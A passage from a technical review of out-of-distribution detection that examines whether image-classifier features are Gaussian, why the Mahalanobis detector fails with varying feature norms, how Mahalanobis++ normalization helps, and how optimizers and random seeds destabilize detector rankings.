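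*Shared Gaussianization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact link between this sphere and the Gaussian. Multiplying a uniformly random direction by an independent random length from a chi distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, for $d$ features, gives a standard Gaussian. Features of length one aren't Gaussian, but in high dimensions each coordinate is close to Gaussian. A coordinate of a uniform point is concentrated near −1 and 1 on a circle, and evenly distributed on an ordinary sphere. With 128 dimensions, its excess kurtosis, a measure of tail weight that is zero for a Gaussian, is only −0.05.

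*InfoNCE Induces Gaussian Distribution* (Betser, Gofer and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a theorem about trained features. The theorem assumes that the two versions of an image align and that feature lengths concentrate around one value. Under these assumptions, projections of the features onto a fixed number of dimensions approach a multivariate Gaussian as the full dimension goes to infinity. A second version needs weaker assumptions but adds a small term to the loss that favours short feature vectors and vanishes in the limit.

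Other results rely on different assumptions. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) interprets InfoNCE as matching two distributions. It assumes that the data come from hidden variables on a sphere, that matching pairs cluster around each other in a specific way, and that there are infinitely many negatives. *Inference via Interpolation* (2024) replaces the product $u\cdot v$ with a squared distance and fixes the average squared length of the features. The highest-entropy distribution under that constraint is a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction.

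All of these Gaussians describe the features of all images together, while the Mahalanobis detector needs a Gaussian for each class. Both assumptions cannot hold when there are only a few well-separated classes, because a mixture of a few well-separated Gaussians is not Gaussian. They could both hold approximately if there were very many classes and the class means were roughly Gaussian. The contrastive results support the background Gaussian in the relative Mahalanobis distance much more strongly than the class Gaussians, because the loss does not use class labels and so nothing in it pushes each class toward a Gaussian.

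Betser and colleagues also compared two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that contrastive training gave nearly Gaussian coordinates, while supervised training gave coordinates that deviated substantially from Gaussian. One would expect such deviations if supervised training pulls the data into ten clusters, but the comparison does not show whether each cluster is Gaussian.

A loss that targets the mean and covariance of a Gaussian does not guarantee Gaussian features. VICReg, a related method, penalises unsuitable variances and covariances instead of comparing images with negatives. *Shared Gaussianization* shows that features with the mean and covariance of a standard Gaussian can minimise VICReg's loss even when they occupy only $2d$ points, two on each coordinate axis.

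### Limits and finite training runs

These theorems establish which feature shapes a loss can produce in the limit of endless training, infinitely many negatives or infinitely many dimensions. They don't determine how close a finite run gets to those shapes. Ji and colleagues (2021), cited by Zhao and colleagues, showed that collapse can occur without weight decay for an idealised continuous form of gradient descent on a simplified model. When Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet9 on FashionMNIST with SGD and no weight decay, NC1 was still about 0.2 after 2,000 epochs. The best run with weight decay reached about 0.02 in 200 epochs.

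The final value of the loss does not determine the geometry either. Two of their SGD runs used the same weight decay but different momentum, 0.7 and 0.9. They ended with almost the same training loss but considerably different collapse metrics.

*Shared Gaussianization* reports a similar case in contrastive learning. Its proposed loss has the same ideal solutions as InfoNCE, yet networks trained with InfoNCE reached lower values of one version of that loss than networks trained on that version from scratch. Users can learn from theory which geometry a loss favours, but they have to measure the features to find out how close a training run came to it.

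## Direct tests of the Gaussian assumption in pretrained models

Early papers differed on whether the Mahalanobis detector's assumptions hold. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) calls the Gaussian assumption "empirically validated" by Lee and colleagues, whose main evidence was that assigning inputs to the nearest class mean labels them accurately. *Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection* (2020) hypothesised that activations need not be Gaussian and added a flexible non-linear component to the Gaussian model. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (2020) examined a small network that classifies four handwritten digits and has a three-dimensional final feature layer, so its features can be plotted. Even in this simple case the classes did not share a covariance matrix, so the paper's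 detector gives each class its own.

Müller and Hein ran much broader tests, on networks that people download and use. A SwinV2-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K classifies ImageNet images with 87.1% accuracy, but the Mahalanobis detector has an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO when it uses this network's features. A ViT-B pretrained on the same data is less accurate, at 84.5%, but the detector's FPR95 with its features is only 31.3%. The ViT-B was trained with augreg, a carefully tuned combination of augmentation and regularization. Müller and Hein suspected that the detector did worse with the SwinV2-B because that network's features violated its assumptions, so they checked the lengths, tails and class variances of the SwinV2-B's training features.

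### Feature norms

In high dimensions, vectors from a single Gaussian nearly all have the same length. If $z$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, its squared norm has

$$\mathbb{E}\|z\|^2=\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)+\|\mu\|^2,\qquad \mathrm{Var}\|z\|^2=\sum_j\left(2\lambda_j^2+4\mu_j^2\lambda_j\right)$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th eigenvector of $\Sigma$ and $\mu_j$ is the component of the mean along it. For a standard Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions, the squared norm has a mean of 1,024 and a variance of 2,048. The norm itself is therefore about 32, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. A vector of length 40 would be about 11 standard deviations out, which is practically impossible.

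Real features vary more in some directions than in others, which weakens the effect. If all the variance lay in 20 equal directions, the norm's standard deviation would be about 16% of its mean instead of 2%. To account for this, Müller and Hein drew samples from the detector's fitted Gaussians, which use each class's mean and a shared covariance matrix, and compared the simulated norms with the real ones. The simulated norms varied little, but the real norms of the SwinV2-B had heavy tails and varied far more, both within and between classes.

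Only the variation in feature length within classes is direct evidence against the Gaussian assumption. Differences between class averages may only mean that the covariances differ, because a class with a larger covariance has longer features on average even if it is perfectly Gaussian. But a Gaussian with a covariance like the fitted one would not produce such a wide range of lengths within a single class.

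The result appeared in more than one architecture. Among four ViT-B networks with the same architecture but different training, three had widely varying feature norms. The augreg network's norms roughly matched what a Gaussian would predict.

### Quantile plots

A quantile plot compares a sample's sorted values with the values a Gaussian would give at the same ranks. In a standard Gaussian, one value in a thousand exceeds 3.1. If one in a thousand exceeds 5 in the data, the plot bends away from the diagonal at that end, which shows that the data have a heavier tail than the Gaussian.

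Müller and Hein subtracted the class mean from each training feature, projected the result onto each of three directions per network, and divided by the standard deviation. The resulting values had much heavier tails than a Gaussian for the SwinV2-B and for a DeiT3-B, a vision transformer trained with another recipe. For the augreg ViT, they were close to Gaussian.

These plots combine the centred features of all 1,000 classes, so they test both assumptions at once. If two equally common Gaussian classes have variances of 1 and 9, for example, their combined deviations from the class means have a kurtosis of about 4.9, against 3 for any Gaussian, because the wider class supplies nearly all the large values. The plot would show heavy tails even though each class is exactly Gaussian.

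### Differences between class variances

The third test measures how far each class's covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ departs from the shared matrix $\Sigma$. Müller and Hein first rescale the feature space so that the shared variance is 1 in every direction. The relative difference for class $c$ along a unit vector $u$ is then $u^\top A_c u$, with

$$A_c=\Sigma^{-1/2}(\Sigma_c-\Sigma)\Sigma^{-1/2}$$

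They square this difference and average it over all directions, which has a closed form for $d$ features:

$$\mathbb{E}_u\left[(u^\top A_c u)^2\right]=\frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(A_c^2)+\mathrm{tr}(A_c)^2}{d(d+2)}$$

The average over classes is the network's deviation score, which is zero if all classes have the same covariance. It was 0.26 for the SwinV2-B, 0.24 for the DeiT3-B and 0.05 for the augreg ViT. The score averages squares, so taking its square root shows that a typical class variance differed from the shared variance by about 51% in the SwinV2-B, 49% in the DeiT3-B and 22% in the augreg ViT. The shared-covariance assumption is therefore only approximately true, even for the augreg ViT.

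Sampling error explains very little of this. With about 1,200 images per class and Gaussian features, chance differences between the estimated variances would add only about 0.002 to the score.

The score also shows how much tail weight the unequal variances can produce in the quantile plots. If every class were exactly Gaussian, the excess kurtosis of the combined features, averaged over directions, would be three times the score. That gives 0.78 for the SwinV2-B and 0.15 for the augreg ViT. Any further excess would have to come from non-Gaussian classes. We can't tell how large this further excess is without kurtosis values for the real features, so the spread of norms within classes is clearer evidence against Gaussian classes.

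### Normality tests by other groups

The main case for Gaussian features comes from Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*. Their detector fits a separate Gaussian to each class, with a separate variance for each feature. It doesn't need the classes to share a covariance, but it ignores correlations between features. They start from theorems in which the parameters of very wide networks approach a Gaussian distribution, and they hypothesise that the features of each class are also approximately Gaussian. They consider it impractical to prove this formally for every modern network and rely on empirical testing instead. On several ImageNet networks, their detector performed significantly better than earlier ones.

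However, good detection is only indirect evidence about how the features are distributed. Rabinowitz and colleagues also left out training images that the network misclassified, which probably removed some of the most atypical ones.

*Igeood* (2022) tests the features of a DenseNet with the Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard check of whether a sample could come from a Gaussian. It averages the test's statistic, which equals 1 for a perfect match, over all features and classes. The average was close to 1 in the hidden layers, but the Gaussian assumption sometimes failed in the last block, which produces the features that current detectors use. *Igeood* advises caution because the test examines features separately.

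Testing one feature at a time can miss a departure from the Gaussian that all the features share. Suppose a class has Gaussian deviations of equal variance in 1,024 dimensions, except that each image multiplies all of its deviations by a common random factor with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10%. Each feature then has an excess kurtosis of only about 0.12, less than the sampling error of about 0.14 with 1,200 images, so most tests would find nothing. But the length of the deviation vector varies by about 10%, compared with 2% for a Gaussian, and this difference would be obvious in a histogram of lengths.

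Several studies reject normality much more firmly, but most of them pool all classes. *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* (2021) tested each of the 2,048 features of Inception-v3, an older ImageNet classifier, and concluded that they are not Gaussian. *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2022) instead projected features onto random directions, since every projection of a multivariate Gaussian is Gaussian. Inception's features failed this test, while features from CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions, came closer to passing. A random projection sums many features, which tends to make it look more Gaussian than the individual features, so a failure on this test is informative. Neither result is much evidence about single classes, because a mixture of 1,000 Gaussian clusters is generally not Gaussian.

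*Why CNN Features Are not Gaussian* (Chapman and Farvardin, 2024) has the same limit. It fitted five standard distributions to the non-zero values of each feature in ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-19 on four image datasets, and measured the fit on test images. The Gaussian fitted very poorly after the first layer. The Gamma and Weibull distributions, which allow skewed shapes and long tails, fitted best. Tails grew longer with depth, but shortened abruptly in the last layer on the two easiest datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. A feature that responds to one class in ten will have a long tail across all images whatever its shape within that class, so these fits don't test the detector's assumption about the distribution within each class.

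Their findings on extreme values matter more for detection. Pairs of features were almost unrelated at ordinary values but tended to become very large together. Removing the largest activations destroyed the networks' accuracy, while removing small ones had little effect. A familiar object can thus produce extreme values in several features at once, and a Gaussian model assigns that very low probability.

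*Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) tests for normality within classes, though on logits rather than features and on the simple MNIST digits. A multivariate test on the ten logits rejected normality for every class. This is also evidence against Gaussian features, because a fixed linear layer would turn Gaussian features into Gaussian logits. However, with thousands of images per class, such a test can reject normality even when the departure is too small to affect a detector, so the tiny p-values are not evidence of a large departure.

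Two further papers give weaker evidence. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows histograms in which the ID features of a ViT-B and a ResNet-50 resemble the positive half of a Gaussian. This shape is skewed, so it fits SCALE's assumption better than the Mahalanobis detector's. *On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations* (2025) found that values inside a network are close to Gaussian before training and stayed so only when a special layer enforced it during training. This suggests that ordinary training moves features away from a Gaussian, at least in the layers the paper examined.

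Joint tests remain rare because, in high dimensions, they react to small sampling deviations. *On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations* therefore tests pairs of channels, and *Training-free Detection of Generated Videos via Spatial-Temporal Likelihoods* (2026) tests each coordinate of its video features separately. This makes the norm comparison by Müller and Hein especially useful, since it combines all the features into a single number.

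### How short features pass as familiar

A poor fit matters for detection only if it changes which inputs the detector accepts. Müller and Hein found that in the SwinV2-B, the Mahalanobis distance rose with the feature norm for both ID and OOD images, so the detector tended to accept images with short features and reject those with long ones, regardless of content. They attribute this to the large differences in average norm between classes. The shared covariance matrix overestimates the spread of classes with short, tightly packed features, so the detector can accept an OOD image whose features are also short.

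They then changed the length of the OOD features directly, leaving their directions and all ID features unchanged. At twice the original length, the detector caught every OOD image. At about half the original length, it accepted all of them, and it continued to do so down to a length of zero, where every OOD image has the same feature vector.

The distance formula explains why the detector accepts a vector of zeros. The average Mahalanobis distance of the training features from their own class means is exactly $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma)=d$, or 1,024 for this network, whatever their distribution. The zero vector's distance from class $c$ is $\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$. If that distance is 500 for even one class, the detector scores the zero vector as more typical than the average training image.

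This error can occur even when the classes are perfectly Gaussian. Distances within a Gaussian class of 1,024 dimensions would cluster around 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45. A distance of 500 would therefore be even more abnormal than one of 1,500, but the detector rejects only the larger distance.

The same mechanism helps explain the failures on NINCO's synthetic unit tests. Black or single-colour images contain little variation and often cause small activations, which make their feature vectors short. In most of the networks examined, short feature vectors had small Mahalanobis distances.

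### Whether OOD features are shorter

Feature-norm detectors assume that OOD images have smaller feature norms than ID images, as Park and colleagues reported. Müller and Hein plotted the norms for a range of ImageNet networks and found that this pattern does not hold for natural photographs. Noise images tended to have small norms, but NINCO images often had larger norms than ImageNet images, both in networks pretrained on larger datasets and in those that were not.

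A detector that rejects short vectors would thus catch many noise images, but it would often rate photographs of unfamiliar classes as more familiar than ImageNet's own. The Mahalanobis detector can still miss such photographs even though their features are long on average, since in the SwinV2-B a large share of the NINCO images had features short enough to pass. *GHOST* relies on a safer premise, because its score adds up deviations from the predicted class's mean in either direction and so does not require unfamiliar images to have short features.

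### Normalization as a repair

Müller and Hein's proposed method, Mahalanobis++, discards the length of each feature vector. It divides every training vector by its norm before computing the class means and the shared covariance, and does the same to the feature vector of each new input. The rest of the detector stays the same.

Normalization brought the quantile plots closer to the diagonal for the SwinV2-B, whose deviation score fell from 0.26 to 0.12, and the DeiT3-B, whose score fell from 0.24 to 0.15. The augreg ViT's score stayed at 0.05. Normalization also spread false alarms more evenly across classes. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the SwinV2-B detector rejected images from 634 of the 1,000 classes without normalization and 728 with it. If rejections were equally likely in every class, a test set with 50 images per class would have them in about 920 classes, so the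 fit was still uneven.

They tested detection with 44 public networks on the five OOD sets that OpenOOD uses with ImageNet-1K. The table gives the average FPR95 before and after normalization for all 44 networks, and for individual networks that improved greatly or got worse.

| Network | All five sets | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 44 networks | 42.5 → 34.9 | 62.5 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 23.0 |
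| SwinV2-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 41.6 → 26.7 | 69.8 → 46.7 | 22.7 → 13.3 |
| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive loss | 95.5 → 44.5 | 98.2 → 71.3 | 93.7 → 26.6 |
| ViT-B, augreg | 25.7 → 28.3 | 44.6 → 49.0 | 13.0 → 14.5 |
| ViT-L, augreg | 21.0 → 23.9 | 36.4 → 41.9 | 10.7 → 11.8 |
| ResNet-50, standard loss | 49.5 → 52.0 | 75.5 → 65.4 | 32.2 → 43.0 |

Normalization lowered the five-set average for 41 of the 44 networks. The largest gain came from a ResNet-50 trained with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes other classes away. Such losses usually compare normalized features, so they do little to constrain feature length directly. Without normalization, the detector's AUROC on this network was 52.9%, close to chance. The other 43 networks still gained about 6.6 points on average, so this network alone does not explain the overall result.

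The relative Mahalanobis distance improved less, from 41.8% to 38.9%, possibly because subtracting the background distance already removes part of the influence of length. On CIFAR-100, average FPR95 over eight networks fell from 52.5% to 44.1%. Müller and Hein describe the gains there as smaller than on ImageNet, although the average drop was slightly larger (8.4 points versus 7.6).

The exceptions have different causes. The two augreg networks already had regular norms, so normalization had little to correct and discarded some useful information. On the standard ResNet-50, normalization improved detection of near-OOD images but considerably worsened detection of far-OOD ones. On a ResNet-101, near-OOD results also improved, from 73.1% to 58.7%, while far-OOD results worsened from 27.7% to 33.4%. In these two ResNets, the feature norm apparently helps to identify images that are very different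 from the training data.

Normalization had similarly uneven effects on the 17 synthetic unit tests. Failures fell from 5 to 0 for a ConvNeXtV2-B, from 10 to 0 for the SwinV2-B, and from 14 to 0 for a ViT-B with CLIP pretraining. Of the 39 networks in the full results, 19 failed no tests after normalization, compared with 4 before. Most of the networks that still failed tests had been trained only on ImageNet-1K. Failures fell only from 16 to 15 for a ConvNeXt-B and rose from 14 to 15 for a DeiT3-B.

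### Whether better normality explains the gain

Müller and Hein conclude that violated assumptions explain the detector's failures. Their results clearly show that varying feature norms cause many of the errors. It is less clear that normalization helps by making the features more nearly Gaussian, because it also removes the differences in norm that were distorting the scores.

Their scaling experiment partly separates the effect of feature length from that of normality. The Gaussian fit to the ID features never changed, yet FPR95 rose from zero to 100% as the OOD features became shorter. The length of OOD features alone can therefore determine the result, and normalization would remove that influence even if it did not make the features more Gaussian.

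Heavy tails also need not harm the ranking of inputs. Suppose every class followed a multivariate $t$ distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, and all classes shared the same covariance matrix and tail weight. Density would still fall as the Mahalanobis distance grew, so the smallest distance would still rank inputs by their density under the nearest class. Unequal covariances can distort the ranking more directly, because the same distance can then correspond to different densities in different classes.

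The normalized features aren't exactly Gaussian either. They all have length one, while the length of a Gaussian vector varies. In 1,024 dimensions this difference can be small, since the length of a standard Gaussian vector varies by only about 2%. The quantile plots might not show other departures from a Gaussian because they cover just three directions per network.

The deviation score covers every direction, so it is a better test of whether Gaussian fit determines detection performance. If fit did determine it, networks with low scores should have low error rates. The table lists the published scores alongside FPR95 on the five OOD sets. Networks marked 1K were trained on ImageNet-1K alone, and those marked 21K were pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

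| Network | Score, raw | Score, normalized | FPR95, raw | FPR95, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, augreg (21K) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 25.7 | 28.3 |
| ViT-B, miil (21K) | 0.12 | 0.09 | 47.1 | 30.4 |
| ViT-B, augreg2 (21K) | 0.14 | 0.07 | 54.2 | 38.2 |
| ViT-B, CLIP | 0.17 | 0.08 | 43.2 | 28.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B (21K) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 33.6 | 24.3 |
| EVA02-B (21K) | 0.21 | 0.14 | 25.5 | 21.0 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B (1K) | 0.22 | 0.14 | 46.3 | 37.5 |
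| ConvNeXt-B (1K) | 0.22 | 0.12 | 54.2 | 44.6 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B (21K) | 0.23 | 0.18 | 25.0 | 21.0 |
| DeiT3-B (21K) | 0.24 | 0.15 | 39.8 | 32.5 |
| SwinV2-B (21K) | 0.26 | 0.12 | 41.6 | 26.7 |

Across these eleven networks, the raw score correlates only weakly with the raw FPR95 (about 0.1), and the correlation turns negative without the augreg ViT. The pretrained ConvNeXtV2-B has one of the worst raw scores but the lowest raw FPR95. After normalization, it has the worst score and still ties for the lowest FPR95.

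This comparison is also limited because the networks differ in architecture, accuracy and pretraining data, all of which affect how far OOD features lie from ID ones. These differences could hide a real effect of fit. Among the four ViT-B networks, which share an architecture, the one with the best fit has by far the lowest raw error rate. The size of the improvement also correlates somewhat more strongly with the change in the score, at about 0.5, but this correlation falls to about 0.1 without the augreg ViT.

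A comparison on identical features supports the same conclusion. Müller and Hein also fitted a Gaussian mixture, a more flexible model, to the normalized features of all 44 networks. Its average FPR95 was 56.3%, against 34.9% for Mahalanobis++. The extra parameters may have been too hard to estimate from the available images, so this doesn't prove that fit is irrelevant. Isolating the effect of normality would require improving the fit without removing the information in the norm. Full normalization removes that information, though Janiak and colleagues offer a version with adjustable strength.

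The evidence that training affects the fit is stronger. The augreg and augreg2 networks in the table have the same architecture and were fine-tuned from the same ImageNet-21K checkpoint, but with different learning rates and augmentation. The augreg2 network is slightly more accurate (85.1% against 84.5%), but its norms vary much more, its deviation score is nearly three times as high, and its raw FPR95 is 54.2% instead of 25.7%. Different fine-tuning of the same checkpoint thus produced one of the best networks for the Mahalanobis detector and one of the worst. Because the learning rate and augmentation changed together, their effects cannot be separated in this comparison.

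## Experiments that change only the optimizer

In *The Effect of Optimization Methods on the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Approaches*, Abdelzad, Czarnecki and Salay (2020) ran a cleaner experiment than the augreg comparison, changing only the optimizer and keeping the network and data fixed. They argued that two networks with the same accuracy can sit in different minima of the loss, and that a detector's assumptions about the features may hold at one minimum but not at another.

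### Seven optimizers on two small datasets

Abdelzad and colleagues trained a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, separately on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). They used seven optimizers: plain SGD and six methods that adapt each weight's step size to its past gradients (Adam, RMSprop, Adamax, Nadam, Adagrad and Adadelta). Five random initializations for each combination of dataset and optimizer gave 70 networks. The OOD inputs were images from whichever of the two datasets the network was not trained on, handwritten characters from 50 alphabets (Omniglot), and two kinds of random noise.

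The experiment compared seven post-hoc detectors. Three use the softmax probabilities directly: MSP, entropy, and the margin between the top two classes. Two more, MC dropout and mutual information, keep dropout on at test time and compare repeated predictions. The last two are ODIN without its input perturbation and the Mahalanobis detector.

Their Mahalanobis detector used the ten logits instead of the features and made the same Gaussian assumption about them. Logits differ from features in that adding the same number to all ten leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but can still change the Mahalanobis distance. Changing the optimizer could therefore alter this detector's scores without altering MSP's.

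The table gives the AUROC of each detector over all seven optimizers. The last column gives the paper's robustness score, for which lower is better. This score can be calculated from the published means and variances.

| Detector | MNIST as ID, Fashion-MNIST as OOD: mean | Variance | Score | Fashion-MNIST as ID, MNIST as OOD: mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 69.1 | 19.6 | 0.064 | 97.9 | 0.49 | 0.007 |
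| MSP | 97.8 | 0.22 | 0.005 | 66.5 | 27.4 | 0.079 |
| ODIN | 98.9 | 0.12 | 0.003 | 74.6 | 41.2 | 0.086 |
| Entropy | 97.9 | 0.22 | 0.005 | 67.4 | 29.0 | 0.080 |
| Margin | 97.6 | 0.21 | 0.005 | 66.1 | 25.8 | 0.077 |
| MC dropout | 97.9 | 0.22 | 0.005 | 82.5 | 12.0 | 0.042 |
| Mutual information | 97.2 | 0.22 | 0.005 | 92.4 | 8.2 | 0.031 |

The Mahalanobis detector was by far the worst and the least stable when MNIST was the training set, but the best and the most stable when the datasets were swapped.

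The paper's most direct evidence about optimizers comes from networks trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on uniform noise. The Mahalanobis detector had a much higher AUROC than MSP with SGD, but a lower one with Adamax. However, the networks' accuracies ranged from 95.6% to 97.1% across the seven optimizers, with Adamax at the bottom and SGD near the top. The MNIST networks were more closely matched, with all seven accuracies between 99.8% and 100%, and the detector with the higher AUROC still changed between Adadelta and Adamax.

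The paper reports these as test accuracies, but Adamax's 99.98% on MNIST would mean two mistakes in 10,000 images, which is hard to believe for such a small network. They may be training accuracies, in which case the networks could differ more on new images than these figures show.

### How the robustness score works

Abdelzad and colleagues wanted a single number that rewards a detector for a high average and for little variation between optimizers. For each optimizer $t$, they take the mean $\mu_t$ and variance $V_t$ of the AUROC over the five networks. They weight each optimizer by the inverse of its standard deviation,

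$$w_t=\frac{1/(\sqrt{V_t}+\epsilon)}{\sum_s 1/(\sqrt{V_s}+\epsilon)}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The combined mean, combined variance and score are then

$$\mu=\sum_t w_t\mu_t,\qquad V=\sum_t w_t\left(V_t+(\mu-\mu_t)^2\right),\qquad \text{score}=\frac{\sqrt V}{\mu}$$

The score is a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. For the Mahalanobis detector on MNIST it is √19.6/69.1 ≈ 0.064, and for ODIN it is √0.12/98.9 ≈ 0.0035.

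The weighting is odd for a measure of robustness because it gives the least weight to the optimizers whose networks vary most in AUROC. For MSP on MNIST, Nadam's five networks had very similar AUROCs, while Adam's varied more, so Nadam gets about 37% of the weight and Adam under 8%. Equal weights would give each optimizer 14% and raise the combined variance from 0.22 to 0.32. The score therefore reflects little of the variation among Adam's networks, which someone who trains with Adam needs to know about.

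In one case the weighting produces a misleading combined figure. For MSP on Fashion-MNIST, with MNIST as OOD, all five Adagrad networks had a detection error (the average of the two error rates at the usual 95% threshold) of exactly 50%. Their variance was therefore zero, and Adagrad received nearly all the weight. The combined detection error was 49.993%, although the other six optimizers averaged between 40.7% and 46.1%. Adagrad's 50% is probably an artefact too, since its average FPR95 of 87.0% implies a detection error of about 46%.

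The score also does not separate stability from good performance. An AUROC close to 100% has little room to vary, and in both halves of the table the detectors with high average AUROCs have low variances. Swapping the in-distribution and out-of-distribution datasets changed the Mahalanobis detector's "robustness" about ninefold, with the same seven optimizers.

### Optimizers or random initializations

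The variances in the table reflect both differences between optimizers and differences between networks that share an optimizer but start from different random weights. The differences within an optimizer are large. For MSP on MNIST, FPR95 ranged from 7.5% to 16.5% across Adam's five networks, while the averages of the seven optimizers ranged from 7.2% to 11.4%.

For MSP, the paper gives the mean and variance for every optimizer, so the effect of the optimizer can be separated from that of random initialization. On MNIST, the variance of AUROC within an optimizer averages 0.27, and the variance between the seven optimizers' means is 0.048. Random initialization alone should produce a variance of about 0.058 between means of five networks. On Fashion-MNIST, the observed variance between means is 7.6 and the expected variance is 5.4, a difference also well within chance. The only hint of a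 real effect is in FPR95 on Fashion-MNIST, where the differences between optimizers are borderline statistically significant, mostly because Adagrad did badly.

The same check can't be done for the Mahalanobis detector, the one that matters most here, because the paper shows that detector's results for individual optimizers only in plots. Its variance of 19.6 on MNIST is about 90 times MSP's, but this much greater sensitivity could be to the optimizer, the initialization or both.

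Abdelzad and colleagues used default optimizer settings, with a learning rate of 0.01 for SGD (without momentum) and 0.001 for Adam, so they compared seven pairs of optimizer and learning rate. They acknowledged that other values might change the results. The listed settings include no weight decay, so the experiment does not test the contrast between Adam and AdamW in neural collapse. They also ended training once the validation loss stopped improving, whereas collapse is strongest late in training.

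### The Gaussian hypothesis

Abdelzad and colleagues suggested two reasons why an optimizer might suit a detector. The first is that some optimizers may find solutions that generalize better, which could help any detector. This fits the finding that SGD was often, though not always, among the best optimizers. The second is that each detector may depend on a different property of the network. The Mahalanobis detector needs Gaussian classes and MSP needs confident predictions, and an optimizer might produce one without the other. They attributed the Mahalanobis detector's poor results on MNIST to logits that may not be Gaussian.

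They did not show this. They ran statistical tests on the networks' features and found no pattern, and some tests failed because too many neurons were inactive. Sparse features themselves violate the assumption, since a feature that equals zero for most images of a class cannot be Gaussian. But the detector used the logits, which need not be sparse even when the features are.

Their own results also suggest that the fit cannot be the whole explanation. By their FPR95 score, the Mahalanobis detector was the best of the seven on Fashion-MNIST networks when the OOD inputs were MNIST digits. Mutual information was best against Omniglot and uniform noise, and ODIN was best against Gaussian noise. The networks' in-distribution logits, and therefore their fit to a Gaussian, were the same in all four tests, and only the OOD logits differed.

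The paper is therefore most useful as a statement of the question. It called for developers of detectors to specify the conditions their methods need and to supply tests for those conditions. Müller and Hein later began to do this for the Mahalanobis detector by measuring norms and variances.

### Five networks with the same accuracy

Later work showed that the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training images, can change detection a great deal on larger networks too. In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained five DenseNet-121 networks on ImageNet-1K with different seeds, and their accuracies all fell between 74.25% and 74.46%. All five networks reached low loss on ImageNet images, but in the smaller CIFAR-10 networks that the team plotted, the loss surfaces for OOD images looked quite different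 between seeds.

The most extreme result came from RankFeat, a detector that removes the strongest component of an image's feature matrix before computing the score. Its FPR95 on iNaturalist ranged from 46.6% with one seed, much better than the energy score's 60.9%, to 84.7% with another, much worse than the energy score's 53.3%. A paper that compared the two detectors on only one network could therefore have found either one better.

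The Mahalanobis detector was also unstable. On Textures, its AUROC ranged from 58.3% to 75.5%, while MSP's stayed between 80.3% and 80.9%. For a vision transformer trained from scratch with three seeds, AUROC on iNaturalist ranged from 37.8% to 54.6% with Mahalanobis and from 89.0% to 89.8% with MSP. Most of the Mahalanobis range on iNaturalist is below the 50% expected by chance.

As a remedy, Fang and colleagues average the features or logits of several networks before applying the detector. With four DenseNets, the Mahalanobis detector's average AUROC on Textures rose from 67.2% to 81.8%. Averaging could make the features more nearly Gaussian, since sums of weakly related variables tend toward a Gaussian distribution, but they did not test this. They also report that averaging usually makes results more stable. Some of that stability comes from the procedure itself, because any two different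 sets of four networks drawn from the same five share three. For the Mahalanobis detector on SUN, a set of scene photographs, however, the standard deviation of FPR95 rose from 1.9 to 4.5 points.

### Details that reorder the detectors

In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) studied the random seed and other details that papers often leave out. They trained all their image networks with SGD, so their results show how much detection can vary when the optimizer stays the same. Ten ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 92.7% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The table gives the AUROC of three detectors on these networks.

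| Detector | SVHN as OOD: mean ± standard deviation | Range | CIFAR-100 as OOD: mean ± standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 76.8 ± 14.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 ± 7.7 | 24.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 78.3 ± 6.3 | 23.0 | 63.9 ± 6.8 | 21.5 |
| MSP | 85.8 ± 1.1 | 3.3 | 85.9 ± 0.4 | 1.3 |

The nearest-neighbour detector ranked anywhere from first to last of the seven detectors on SVHN, depending on the seed. The choice of test images explains almost none of this variation. When Szyc and colleagues drew 100 random samples of OOD images for the same network, AUROC varied by about one point.

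They attribute the instability to the difficulty of modelling each class in about 2,000 dimensions from 5,000 images. That may be part of the cause, but the nearest-neighbour detector varied most, and it does not estimate a covariance matrix. The features themselves must have changed from seed to seed in ways that barely affected accuracy.

The 50-point range may not be typical, either. In another experiment, Szyc and colleagues retrained the ResNet ten times on different random splits of the images into training and test sets. These networks were more accurate, at 94.4%, and the ranges on SVHN were smaller, at 11.7 points for nearest neighbours and 5.3 for Mahalanobis. A new split changes the training data, so it might be expected to cause more variation than a new seed. A range as large as 50 points therefore seems to depend on the particular set-up.

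Other details also affected AUROC. On SVHN, it fluctuated from epoch to epoch late in training, after accuracy had levelled off, so the choice of when to stop could change which detector scored highest. The largest-logit score had AUROCs of 70.1%, 80.1% and 89.0% on SVHN with three public implementations of a "ResNet" for CIFAR-10. The Mahalanobis detector ranged from 60.3% to 91.0% across six augmentation settings, which also changed accuracy, from 83.6% to 94.8%. That 31-point range in AUROC is not much wider than the 23-point range across ten seeds with the same augmentation.

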